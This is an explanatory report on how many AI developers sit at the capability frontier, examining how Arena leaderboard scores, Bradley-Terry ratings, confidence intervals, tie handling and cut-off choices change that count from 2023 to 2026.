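# How many developers are at the AI frontier, and what leaderboards can say about it

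## What it means to count the developers at the frontier

The AI frontier is the highest capability that any model has shown on a stated measure as of a stated date. Analysts, investors and officials often describe competition in AI by counting the companies at the frontier and those close behind. They usually take these counts from a leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by score. The one they use most is Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena took its present name in January 2026, and older texts call it Chatbot Arena or LMArena.

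Two counts of the developers at the frontier can differ and both be correct. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) published the scores on Arena's boards for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. On the text conversation board, Google, Meta and Anthropic each had a model within 25 points of the top score. On the web development board, only Anthropic did. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had no model within 25 points of the top on either board.

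### What the words cover

A model is a trained system, and a developer is the company that trained it. A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at the top on a stated measure, or so close to the top that the difference could be sampling error. A near-frontier developer's best model trails the top by a small stated distance, in points or months, but there is no agreed limit on that distance. The 25-point rule counts both kinds of company together.

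Leaderboards rank models, and it is easy to forget to group them by developer. On 22 November Arena (2026) ranked 427 models for text. Anthropic held eight of the first fifteen places, Google four and Meta three. Some entries were the same model at different settings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was seventh at its "High" setting and thirteenth without it. A reader told only that fifteen models are within 35 points of the top therefore learns very little about how many companies are there.

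Arena uses the terms rather loosely. Its text board labels Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "Frontier" and describes the performance of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model by the Chinese company Xiaomi that scores 46 points less, as near-frontier. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking of AI agents that do programming work, Gemini 4 Carbon is labeled near-frontier, at least 170 points below the leader. The two scales differ, so the gaps are not directly comparable, but Arena does not seem to define the terms by a fixed distance. The text board also lists ten models as "on the frontier" in an economist's sense, meaning that no cheaper model scores as high. The lowest-scoring of these is Granite 4.1 8B, 222 points below the top, and none is by Anthropic or Meta.

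Writers on governance have their own definitions of a frontier developer, and statutes use still others. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) defines a frontier AI developer as any organization that develops frontier AI models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The paper also lists alternative definitions. One includes models that come close to the average of the most capable existing models, provided they also differ from other models in scale or design. Another includes models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. A company that meets the danger test still meets it after a rival pulls ahead, so a count based on danger tends to grow, while a count based on distance from the leader can shrink suddenly.

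Access to models also matters, because anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, whereas a closed model is available only through its developer or a host. When an open-weight model reaches some level, everyone with enough hardware can run a model at that level the same day, and the number of developers there no longer measures how many parties can use one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 49 points on Arena in March 2026, so no open-weight model would have qualified under the 25-point rule.

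### The four choices

Counting frontier developers requires choosing a model to represent each company, a measure, a cut-off and a date. The five developers in the table below and their scores are invented. "Public" means that anyone can use the model.

| Developer | Chat, June, best public model | Chat, June, best model of any kind | Coding, June, best public model | Chat, March, best public model |
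|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1,500 | 1,535 | 1,555 | 1,470 |
| Birch | 1,492 | 1,492 | 1,540 | 1,466 |
| Cedar | 1,478 | 1,478 | 1,600 | 1,450 |
| Dogwood | 1,462 | 1,512 | 1,530 | 1,448 |
| Elm | 1,452 | 1,452 | 1,490 | 1,410 |
| **Within 25 points of the top** | **3** | **2** | **1** | **4** |

Start with the public chat models in June. Alder, Birch and Cedar are within 25 points of the top, and the count is three.

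If each company is instead judged by its best model, whether or not outsiders can use it, the count falls to two. Alder has an unreleased model at 1,535, and Dogwood has one at 1,512 that a few chosen customers already use. Birch and Cedar drop out, although their models are as good as before. A middle course is to accept any released model, even one with only a handful of users. Dogwood then leads, with Alder and Birch within 25 points of it. The count is back at three, but Dogwood has replaced Cedar, so two analysts can agree on the number and still disagree about which companies to include.

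Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can get worldwide, by download, through an API or in a service such as an app. A developer can list a model slightly early if it publicly promises general availability within two weeks. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under anonymous labels, but Arena shares those results with them privately. A count based on Arena therefore covers the models that companies have chosen to offer and doesn't show how far ahead their unreleased models are.

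Changing the measure has the largest effect in the table. Cedar is third in chat but alone at the top in coding. ITHome warns readers of its weekly figures not to compare scores across boards, which are independent of one another, and says the scores reflect what users like more than absolute ability. Measures that do not use models' answers can give yet another list. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta as the best-resourced frontier developers. OpenAI and xAI are missing from both November counts. A company can have a great deal of computing power and still have a middling model. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, ranks firms on model quality, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research, which is closer to a forecast of who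 will lead at the end of the year than a measure of who leads now.

In the invented example, the choice of cut-off alone can change the count from one developer to five. Among the public chat models in June, only Alder is at the very top. Counting Alder, two developers are within 10 points of the top, three within 25, four within 40 and all five within 50. None of these cut-offs marks a natural boundary. On Arena's scale, a 25-point lead means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 54 times in 100, and nothing changes abruptly at that point. The AI Index puts four companies within 25 points of one another in March 2026 and, in the next sentence, places six in the "top tier", the last of them 79 points behind the first. On the November text board, the 25-point rule admitted three developers, and a 50-point rule would have admitted at least six.

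A statistical tie is a less firm criterion than it looks, because it depends on the number of votes. Arena publishes a rank spread beside each score, which gives the best and worst rank the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. As votes accumulate, these ranges narrow, and a company can lose its tie with the leader although neither model has changed. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, by the publishers of an investor's yearly report, applies a stricter criterion, under which only a developer that reaches number one on a major leaderboard takes the lead. It also considers whether a Chinese lab could hold first place long enough to change how markets see it.

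A count also means little without a date. In the invented example, four developers qualify in March but only three in June, because Dogwood improved more slowly than Alder. Real boards change faster. Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), from an Iranian news agency, gives Arena's web-development scores for 21 August 2026, when Anthropic and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Alibaba, qualified under the 25-point rule. Three months later, only Anthropic did. On text, the count rose. The scores in ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) for the week of 5 to 11 October yield two developers, Google and Anthropic, and Meta became the third in November with a new model, Muse Wonder.

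### Why forecasters want the number

If one developer is alone at the frontier, its decision to hold back a capability delays that capability for everyone for as long as the lead lasts. The same decision changes little if four others are a few weeks behind. The number of developers at the frontier also affects how many parties an agreement would need and how soon many others will have a capability that one company has now.

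On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, and 67 forecasters estimated six. A companion question, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), concerned a commitment to constrain what the labs' AI can do. Forecasters eventually gave it a 0.5% chance. They gave a 7% chance that every frontier lab would be working with at least one other on safety research at the start of 2030. Each new frontier lab could help supply the three signatories the statement needs, but could also hold out from the research arrangement, which needs every lab to take part.

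These questions define the frontier by the computing power used in training, not by votes or test scores. In a copy of *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* on the prediction market Manifold, the frontier labs of April 2023 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, and the labs that would join them with roughly ten times more training compute include Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face. None of the eight is Chinese. Yet *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) resolved as yes in May 2024, within a year of being asked. State of AI treats China's arrival as still to come, but both can be right because State of AI tests for first place on a leaderboard.

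People working on governance mostly use the count to judge whether a scheme is workable. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4 times a year and would pass one billion dollars by 2027, which only a few large companies and governments could afford. The paper argues that so few developers might find it easier to coordinate on responsible development, but it also raises concern about a lack of public oversight. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that regulators approve frontier models, also expects there to be few developers. As the number of firms grows, regulators have more inspections to staff and more approvals to run at once, which slows each one down and makes scrutiny of any one project less reliable. The paper considers this a shallow problem because the cost of training keeps most firms out.

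*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers the opposite possibility. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text, and a lack of computing power for this stage has been a main obstacle to new entrants. If the cost of pretraining falls and progress comes to depend on uncertain breakthroughs, more companies could reach the limit of what pretraining can achieve. Investors might then spread their money over many risky firms instead of backing one favourite, and power would shift away from the current leaders.

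The disagreement is partly about what to count. High costs limit who can set a new record much more than who can match an old one. An agreement about the newest capabilities may therefore need only a few signatories, while one about last year's capabilities may need a great many. Similarly, more models pass a fixed compute threshold over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would have used more than 10^26 operations in training by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. A regulator using that threshold would face twenty times as many models even if the number of leading companies stayed the same.

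Evidence about which developers have reached the frontier comes from votes on anonymous answers, scored tests, indices that combine those tests, and estimates of how many months one developer lags behind another. It also comes from market shares, legal thresholds and membership lists, which businesses and governments use for their own purposes.

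## How votes become an Arena score, and how firm the order is

Arena's users choose between two answers at a time, and a statistical formula turns their choices into the scores on the leaderboard. The gap between two companies' scores therefore depends on the formula as well as the votes, and so does any count of companies based on a points cut-off.

### From a battle to a score

A battle begins when a user types a question or request on any subject. Two unnamed models answer, and the user can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting options: one answer is better, the other is better, a tie, or both are bad. After the vote, the site reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't affect the ranking, and neither do votes in the mode where users pick the two models themselves.

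Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters from July 2025 that removed about 10% of votes because they were on repeats of very common prompts. Another filter removes conversations in which the user tried to make the models identify themselves, which account for less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, Arena has dropped the votes of users whose choices look arbitrary.

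Arena picks some pairs of models for comparison more often than others. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, describes a rule that favors the pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. These tend to be closely matched pairs and pairs with few votes so far. The calculation gives votes on common pairs less weight so that those pairs don't dominate the result. If one pair appears ten times as often as another, each vote on it counts a tenth as much.

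A plain win percentage would be unfair to a model that had mostly met strong opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each AI model a strength, written θ, and makes the chance that model i beats model j depend only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

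Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance. To find the strengths, a computer searches for the values that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. If w_ij is the number of times i beat j, it maximizes the likelihood, which is the product over all pairs, taken in both directions:

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i \neq j} P(i \text{ beats } j)^{\,w_{ij}}$$

At the maximum, the wins the formula predicts for each model across all its opponents add up to the model's actual number of wins (after weighting, if the votes have weights).

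In an invented example, three models, A, B and C, meet in 100 battles per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 60 times. The first two results alone would predict about 69 wins for A over C. The formula gives each model only one strength, so it cannot reproduce all three results. The best fit puts A 47 points above B on Arena's scale, and B 47 points above C. This predicts 57 wins for A against B and 63 against C, which add up to the 120 that A actually won. The gap between two models on the leaderboard can therefore differ from their head-to-head record, because it can depend largely on their battles against other models.

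The original formula doesn't cover ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each win or loss enters the likelihood twice, and each tie enters once as a win and once as a loss. Splitting ties brings two models' scores closer together. If A wins 50 of 100 battles against B, loses 30 and ties 20, then with ties split, A's record is 60 to 40 and the gap is 70 points. If Arena ignored ties, the record would be 50 to 30 and the gap 89 points.

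### What a gap in points means

Arena stretches the strengths so that they resemble chess ratings. On this scale a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For a lead of d points, the leader's chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

This is the same curve as before in different units, with one unit of θ equal to about 174 points.

| Lead in points | Leader's win rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
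| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 to 1 |
| 25 | 53.6% | 1.15 to 1 |
| 39 | 55.6% | 1.25 to 1 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 1.33 to 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |

When two models' scores are close, each seven points of difference adds about one percentage point to the higher-scoring model's win rate, which counts a tie as half a win. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30% to 40% of battles in three public sets of Arena data ended in a tie. If 35 battles in 100 are ties, a model with a 25-point lead wins about 36 and loses about 29, so someone who put a single question to both models would fairly often prefer the weaker one.

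The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of its predictions. Whoever calculates the scores therefore has to choose their overall level. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero. Huang and colleagues report that Arena used Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model by the French company Mistral, as an anchor by fixing its score at 1,114 points, which set the level of every other score. LMArena's public ranking software, *Arena-Rank*, comes with a sample leaderboard made from data the company published in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads it with 1,124 points, but this score cannot be compared with Mixtral's 1,114 because the sample does not use the same anchor.

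For the same reason, a gap expressed as a percentage of a score is arbitrary. The arithmetic here is an illustration, not taken from a published source. If one model scores 1,503 points and another 1,464, the lead is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score. If Mixtral 8x7B were set to zero instead of 1,114, the two scores would become 389 and 350, and the same lead would be 11%. If the scale were shifted so that the weaker model had 10 points, the lead would be 390%. Readers may therefore think the models are practically level at 2.7% or the leader is well clear at 11%, even though the votes are the same. The point gap and win rate don't change with the scale's zero point. In all three cases the lead is 39 points, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 55.6% of the time.

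### How precise a score is

A different group of users asking different questions would have produced slightly different scores. Arena expresses this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, the "plus or minus" beside each score. On the text board for 23 to 29 November 2026, as published by ITHome, Gemini 4 Carbon has a score of 1,527 plus or minus 10, based on 4,255 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a narrower interval of plus or minus 3, based on 84,109 votes.

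A rough calculation gives about the same size for these intervals. With 4,255 votes in evenly matched battles, chance alone moves a win rate by no more than about 1.5 percentage points either way, 95% of the time. Each percentage point corresponds to seven Arena points, so the margin is about 10 Arena points either way. Halving the interval takes about four times as many votes, so even a very good model's score is imprecise for the first weeks after it is listed.

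Until July 2025, Arena computed the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew many random samples from the votes, calculated the scores for each sample and measured how much they varied. It then switched to a direct formula, which gave nearly the same intervals with far less computation. In the same update, it introduced an improved reweighting scheme that gives rarer battles more weight, to be fair to new models, which have few votes, and to retired ones, which can't collect any more. But when a few votes carry a lot of weight, chance results among them move the scores further. The intervals therefore widened, and Arena told readers to expect more ties in the rankings.

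A count of companies "tied for first" could therefore have risen in July 2025 without any change in the models. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from the tenth of its ordinary one-model chats that it had been turning into battles. The extra votes narrow the intervals, which tends to break ties and lower the count.

#### Rank spreads

In November 2025 LMArena, as the company was then called, changed how it shows ties. Until then it published only the best rank that each model's interval allowed. This favored new models, because their wider intervals allowed a higher best rank. Since the change, the site has given every model a unique rank by score and shown the rank spread beside it.

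A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. (The company's printed formula for the worst rank would also count the model itself, which would make every worst rank one place too low.) Applied to the first ten models on the November text board, the rule gives these results for the top five:

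| Model | Developer | Score | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1,527 ± 10 | 1,517–1,537 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1,520 ± 5 | 1,515–1,525 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,512 ± 8 | 1,504–1,520 | 1 | 10 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 1,512 ± 6 | 1,506–1,518 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,507 ± 6 | 1,501–1,513 | 3 | 10 |

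Muse Wonder's interval runs from 1,506 to 1,518. No other model's interval begins above 1,518, so Muse Wonder could be first. The margin is narrow, since Gemini 4 Carbon's interval begins at 1,517 and the published figures are rounded. Seven of the other nine models in the top ten have intervals that reach above 1,506, so Muse Wonder could also be eighth, or lower if a model outside the top ten has a wide enough interval. Claude Opus 5.5 is third at best, because its interval ends at 1,513 and the intervals of two Gemini models lie entirely above that.

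Two developers, Google and Meta, are tied for first if a tie means that a model's rank spread includes first place. LMArena's announcement uses a looser definition, under which two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. Gemini 4 Carbon could rank as low as fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 as high as third, so they count as tied although their intervals don't touch. By this definition, every model in the top ten is tied with the leader, including Claude Opus 4.7, which is 26 points behind, and the number of developers tied for first rises to three with Anthropic.

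A direct test of the difference between two scores is stricter than either definition of a tie. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Muse Wonder by 15 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is the square root of 10² + 6², or about 12 points. The lead is larger than that, so Carbon would rank ahead even though the two intervals overlap slightly, and Google would be the only developer at the top. The same ten scores can therefore put one, two or three developers at the top, depending on how the analyst defines a tie.

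#### What the intervals leave out

The intervals in the Arena-Rank example are set at the 95% level for each model separately. If the live board works the same way, about 20 of its more than 400 models have true scores outside their intervals, even when every assumption holds. Someone who compares the leader with dozens of rivals will sometimes find a gap that is due only to chance. To allow for this, Chiang and colleagues' original design used one joint set of intervals for the whole list. These intervals are wider, but they keep the risk of understating any model's rank below a chosen limit.

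The standard calculation of a score's confidence interval treats votes as independent, as if a different person had cast each one. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that Arena's public data do not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. A thousand votes from fifty regular users with similar tastes contain less information than a thousand votes from strangers. If such repeat voting is common, the published intervals are too narrow, though nobody can tell from the public data by how much. The intervals also don't cover errors that more votes would not fix, such as a general preference for long answers.

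### How few votes can decide first place

Huang and colleagues tested the firmness of the order differently, by asking how few votes they could delete to change the leader if they could choose which ones. They could not try every combination, since 57,477 votes form more than 1.6 billion pairs alone. Instead, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, deleted the most influential votes, and recalculated the scores. The recalculation confirms every change of leader they report. But the method can miss some combinations, so failing to find one does not prove that a ranking is firm.

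In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes from the early GPT-4 period, deleting two votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview. In both of the deleted votes, a GPT-4 preview had lost to a much weaker model. One user had asked how to make Python code that others can install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B. Another had asked for ideas for C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. The researchers showed both pairs of answers to a later model, GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 answers as clearly better. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five, and deleting one changed which were in the top ten.

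Both GPT-4 previews are OpenAI's, so the swap at the top changed the leading model but not the leading developer. The deletion that altered the top ten did change the order of companies lower down, because it swapped Google's Gemini Pro with Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B.

The researchers also ran the test on other leaderboards and on two sports. One of the leaderboards was MT-bench, an older chatbot benchmark with 80 prepared questions. The researchers used the version judged by humans, mostly graduate students.

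| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (text) | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking is firmer because its questions are carefully designed and its judges are more skilled. That may be part of the reason, but the gap between the leading models also matters a great deal. A Bradley-Terry order is fragile wherever the best competitors are nearly equal. After the researchers removed the second-placed model from the Arena data, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of two. With the second to fifth models removed, it took 63. MT-bench also compares only six models,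 which leaves less room for a close rival. Basketball results don't depend on voters' judgment, yet removing 17 of almost 110,000 games changes which team comes first.

Even when the researchers ranked the models by their confidence intervals, deleting 29 votes, or 0.05% of the Arena data, changed which models came first. The intervals describe how much the scores would vary from one random sample of votes to another, while the deletion test finds the votes within a single sample whose removal would change the result.

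This is a worst-case test, and losing a few votes does not usually change the leader. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, almost 600, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% deleted at random, it stayed the same in 97% of trials. In the other data sets, random deletions of 1% never changed the leader. The test also can't show that the two decisive votes were mistakes or that anyone cheated. Even if the count is accurate, though, a lead that depends on two votes is weak evidence that the leader is better.

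The 0.003% figure does not necessarily apply to later leaderboards. In November 2026 the first two models on the text board were seven points apart. A rough calculation from the Bradley-Terry likelihood suggests that closing this gap would mean deleting about 90 of the 4,255 votes behind Gemini 4 Carbon, or about 2% of them. That is still not many, but Huang and colleagues found that larger gaps are harder to overturn, so a lead of 50 or 100 points is more secure. The worst-case test is a good reason to distrust a headline about who is number one, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a company 100 points down is behind.

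A small number of votes can decide whether a company close to a cut-off is included, just as they can decide whether a model close to first place ranks first. If a rule includes companies whose best model is within 25 points of the leader, a company 24 or 26 points behind could fall on either side.

### Other ways to calculate the ranking

Arena used Elo, the rating system from chess, until it switched to the Bradley-Terry model in December 2023. Elo updates the scores after every battle. The winner gains K × (1 − p) points and the loser loses the same number, where p is the winner's chance of winning, calculated from the scores before the battle, and K is a number that someone has to choose. If K is 32, a common setting, beating an equally rated model earns 16 points and beating a higher-rated one earns more.

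Elo works through the battles one at a time, so recent results influence the scores more than old ones, and the same votes in a different order give different scores. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time. But a fixed version of an AI model doesn't improve or decline, as the computer scientist Roland Daynauth points out in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. The Bradley-Terry calculation uses all the votes at once, so their order has no effect.

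*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), a University of Michigan study, compared four ranking systems on 244,978 Arena battles between 57 models. Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, it tested Glicko, which refines Elo by recording how uncertain each rating is, and a Markov chain method, in which imaginary walkers move from model to model and tend to end up at the winners.

The first test used groups of three models in which A usually beat B and B usually beat C. Bradley-Terry kept the three in that order 77% of the time, Elo 68%, Glicko 57% and the Markov chain 51%. The second test held back a quarter of the battles and measured how well each system predicted the number of wins for each pair. Elo did best on this test, scoring 0.90 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, followed by Glicko at 0.88, Bradley-Terry at 0.82 and the Markov chain at 0.77.

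Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo because its rankings changed with the choice of K and stayed unstable even after they averaged over more than 1,000 orderings of the battles. They recommend Glicko for large, uneven data like Arena's. Some models in the data had 30,416 battles and others only 954. They also argue that Bradley-Terry can rank a new model too high after a short run of wins. This is a fair criticism of the raw rank, which doesn't account for the number of votes, but it applies less to the rank spread, which is wide for a model with few votes.

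Tang and colleagues got a different result for prediction. They took the battles in chronological order and predicted each result, including draws, before updating the scores. Elo was the worst of their four systems, typically by 3.6 percentage points, while Bradley-Terry, Glicko-2 and TrueSkill (a system Microsoft researchers designed for matching Xbox players) were almost level. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but together they give little reason to think one system predicts best in general. Better reasons to use Bradley-Terry on Arena are its stability and the ease of calculating intervals for it.

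The choice of rating system changes the order. In the Michigan data, the Bradley-Terry ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the Elo ranking and 0.81 with the Glicko ranking, where 1 would mean an identical order. These figures cover all 57 models, and most of the disagreement could be far from the top. Still, 0.81 is low enough that the number of companies in the top ten might depend on the method.

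#### Ties

Counting a tie as half a win for each model assumes that a tie is evidence of equal strength. Tang and colleagues tested this on 106,000 battles and found that models with close scores tied about as often as models with scores far apart, though ties were slightly rarer in the tenth of battles with the widest gaps.

The question had more effect on whether a vote was a draw. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective. Two models asked for the capital of France will both get it right, so a tie doesn't show which is better at harder questions. When the researchers ignored draws in updating the scores, Bradley-Terry's predictions became about 1% more accurate in relative terms, even though the test still included draws.

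Leaving out ties brings only a 1% improvement, but it widens the gaps between models considerably. Suppose the leader in a pair of models wins 36 battles in 100, loses 29 and ties 35. Its lead is 25 points if ties are split, as Arena does, and about 39 if they are left out. A 25-point rule therefore includes more companies under Arena's method than it would if Arena left ties out.

Since 2026, Arena has also created battles from ordinary chats. Users can skip the vote in these battles but can't record a tie, so every vote that counts is a win or a loss. As these votes become a larger share of the total, the gaps between models would tend to grow, even if people's preferences stay the same. The 25-point counts from 2025 and late 2026 may therefore not be fully comparable.

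Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, kept the ties and tried to model them. In the older of the two standard approaches, from 1967, a judge declares a tie whenever the difference between two competitors falls below a threshold that is the same for every pair, so close competitors tie more often. On Arena's data, this approach and a later variant missed the observed number of ties by more than 10%. Ameli and colleagues let the threshold vary from pair to pair, with a contribution from each of the two models, and reduced the error about a hundredfold. A formula with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, but an improvement this large suggests that some pairs of models produce more ties than others for reasons that a single score cannot capture.

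#### Dependence between models

The Bradley-Terry formula looks only at the difference between two strengths. It ignores whether the two models tend to do well on the same questions. Ameli and colleagues add this by treating a model's performance as an average plus a random part that varies from battle to battle, an idea that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. The random parts of two models can be correlated. What then decides the win rate is the difference between the averages divided by the typical size of the random difference:

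$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_{ii} + \sigma_{jj} - 2\sigma_{ij}}}$$

Here μ is a model's average performance, σ_ii and σ_jj measure how much each model's performance varies, and σ_ij measures how much the two vary together. If two models succeed and fail on the same questions, σ_ij is large and the bottom of the fraction is small, so a model with a slightly higher average wins a large share of the battles. If the models have very different strengths and weaknesses, the same difference in averages can produce a win rate much closer to 50%.

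Arena's figures may hide such patterns because they average over all kinds of questions. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) instead calculates a separate range of ranks for each type of task, using Arena's public set of 140,000 votes and an adapted version of its ranking code.

Ameli and colleagues use the correlations to sort models into performance tiers. These tiers are an attractive alternative to a fixed cut-off for counting frontier developers, because they are based on how models perform against one another. But someone still has to decide how similar two models must be to share a tier, and that decision affects the count much as the choice between a 25-point and a 50-point cut-off does.

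## Counting developers by Arena score, 2023 to 2026

In early 2023 OpenAI was clearly alone at the top of Arena. Its best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, so voters would have preferred OpenAI's answer about three times in four. These figures come from the Arena score history that Stanford HAI exported in March 2026 for its AI Index. By March 2026 four developers had models within 25 points of the top. In November three did, including Meta, which had been 168 points behind in March.

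### From one leader to four

The gap shrank during 2024, as Google, Anthropic and others released stronger models. In the previous edition of the AI Index, the first- and fourth-ranked developers were about 97 points apart. In March 2026 the difference was 22 points, with Anthropic at 1,503, xAI at 1,495, Google at 1,494 and OpenAI at 1,481.

A span like this fixes the number of developers at four and measures how far the fourth is below the first. This avoids the points cut-off that the usual count needs, but the result depends heavily on the fourth developer's score. Stanford HAI calls the four "models", though each is the best model from a different developer.

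Between the two editions, Arena changed how it weights votes, which could explain some of the narrowing. But the leader's expected win rate over the fourth developer fell from 64% to 53%, and the new weights are unlikely to explain most of that drop.

The gap between closed and open-weight models changed less steadily. In May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model, by 174 points. By August 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had narrowed the gap to 7 points. In February 2025 R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was 5 points behind OpenAI's o1. New closed models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then widened the gap, which reached 49 points by March 2026.

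### The six developers in the "top tier"

The AI Index names six companies in Arena's top tier: Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but its own data don't support that list. The table collects every developer score that Stanford HAI gives for March 2026.

| Developer | Score | Points behind the top | In the "top tier"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 0 | Yes |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | Yes |
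| Google | 1,494 | 9 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 1,464 | 39 | No |
| Z.ai | 1,454 | 49 | No |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | Yes |
| Mistral | 1,416 | 87 | No |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 | No |

No cut-off in points produces exactly the Index's six developers. A 50-point cut-off also gives six, but they include ByteDance and Z.ai instead of Alibaba and DeepSeek. A cut-off loose enough to include DeepSeek gives eight, and Mistral misses it by only 8 points.

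The likely explanation is a chart in the same chapter that plots the scores of eight "select providers". The six names in the top tier are the first six on that chart, which omits ByteDance and Z.ai. Elsewhere, the chapter lists ByteDance's model as the best Chinese model and Z.ai's as the best open-weight one.

Other developers may be missing too. Arena's board of 22 November still ranks many older models, with Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 at 94th, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 121st and DeepSeek's best pre-V4 model at 129th. DeepSeek V4 joined the board only in April, according to Arena's changelog, so Baidu and Moonshot were probably ahead of DeepSeek in March as well.

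The count also depended on the date within the month. Chinaz's *AI日报*, a Chinese news digest, reported in March that a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max had scored 1,464, which made Alibaba fifth among companies. That score is 15 points above Alibaba's in the AI Index and level with ByteDance's. Using it raises the count under a 50-point rule from six developers to seven.

Some summaries have made the list more misleading. The United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* puts all six companies within 25 points of each other. The AI Index makes that claim only about the first four, so the summary adds two developers to the frontier.

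### Recounting on the text board

Scores from different months are comparable only if the scale hasn't changed, which we can check with a model that was on the leaderboard throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 led in March with 1,503 points and still had 1,503 in the last week of November, so the scale seems to have barely changed.

The top developers' scores were even closer in early September than in March. ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Anthropic at 1,507, Google at 1,494, Moonshot at 1,489 and Z.ai at 1,482 for 31 August to 6 September. A snapshot of Arena's own board from the same month has Meta at 1,500. At least five developers, including Anthropic, were therefore within 25 points of the top score, with Z.ai exactly 25 behind.

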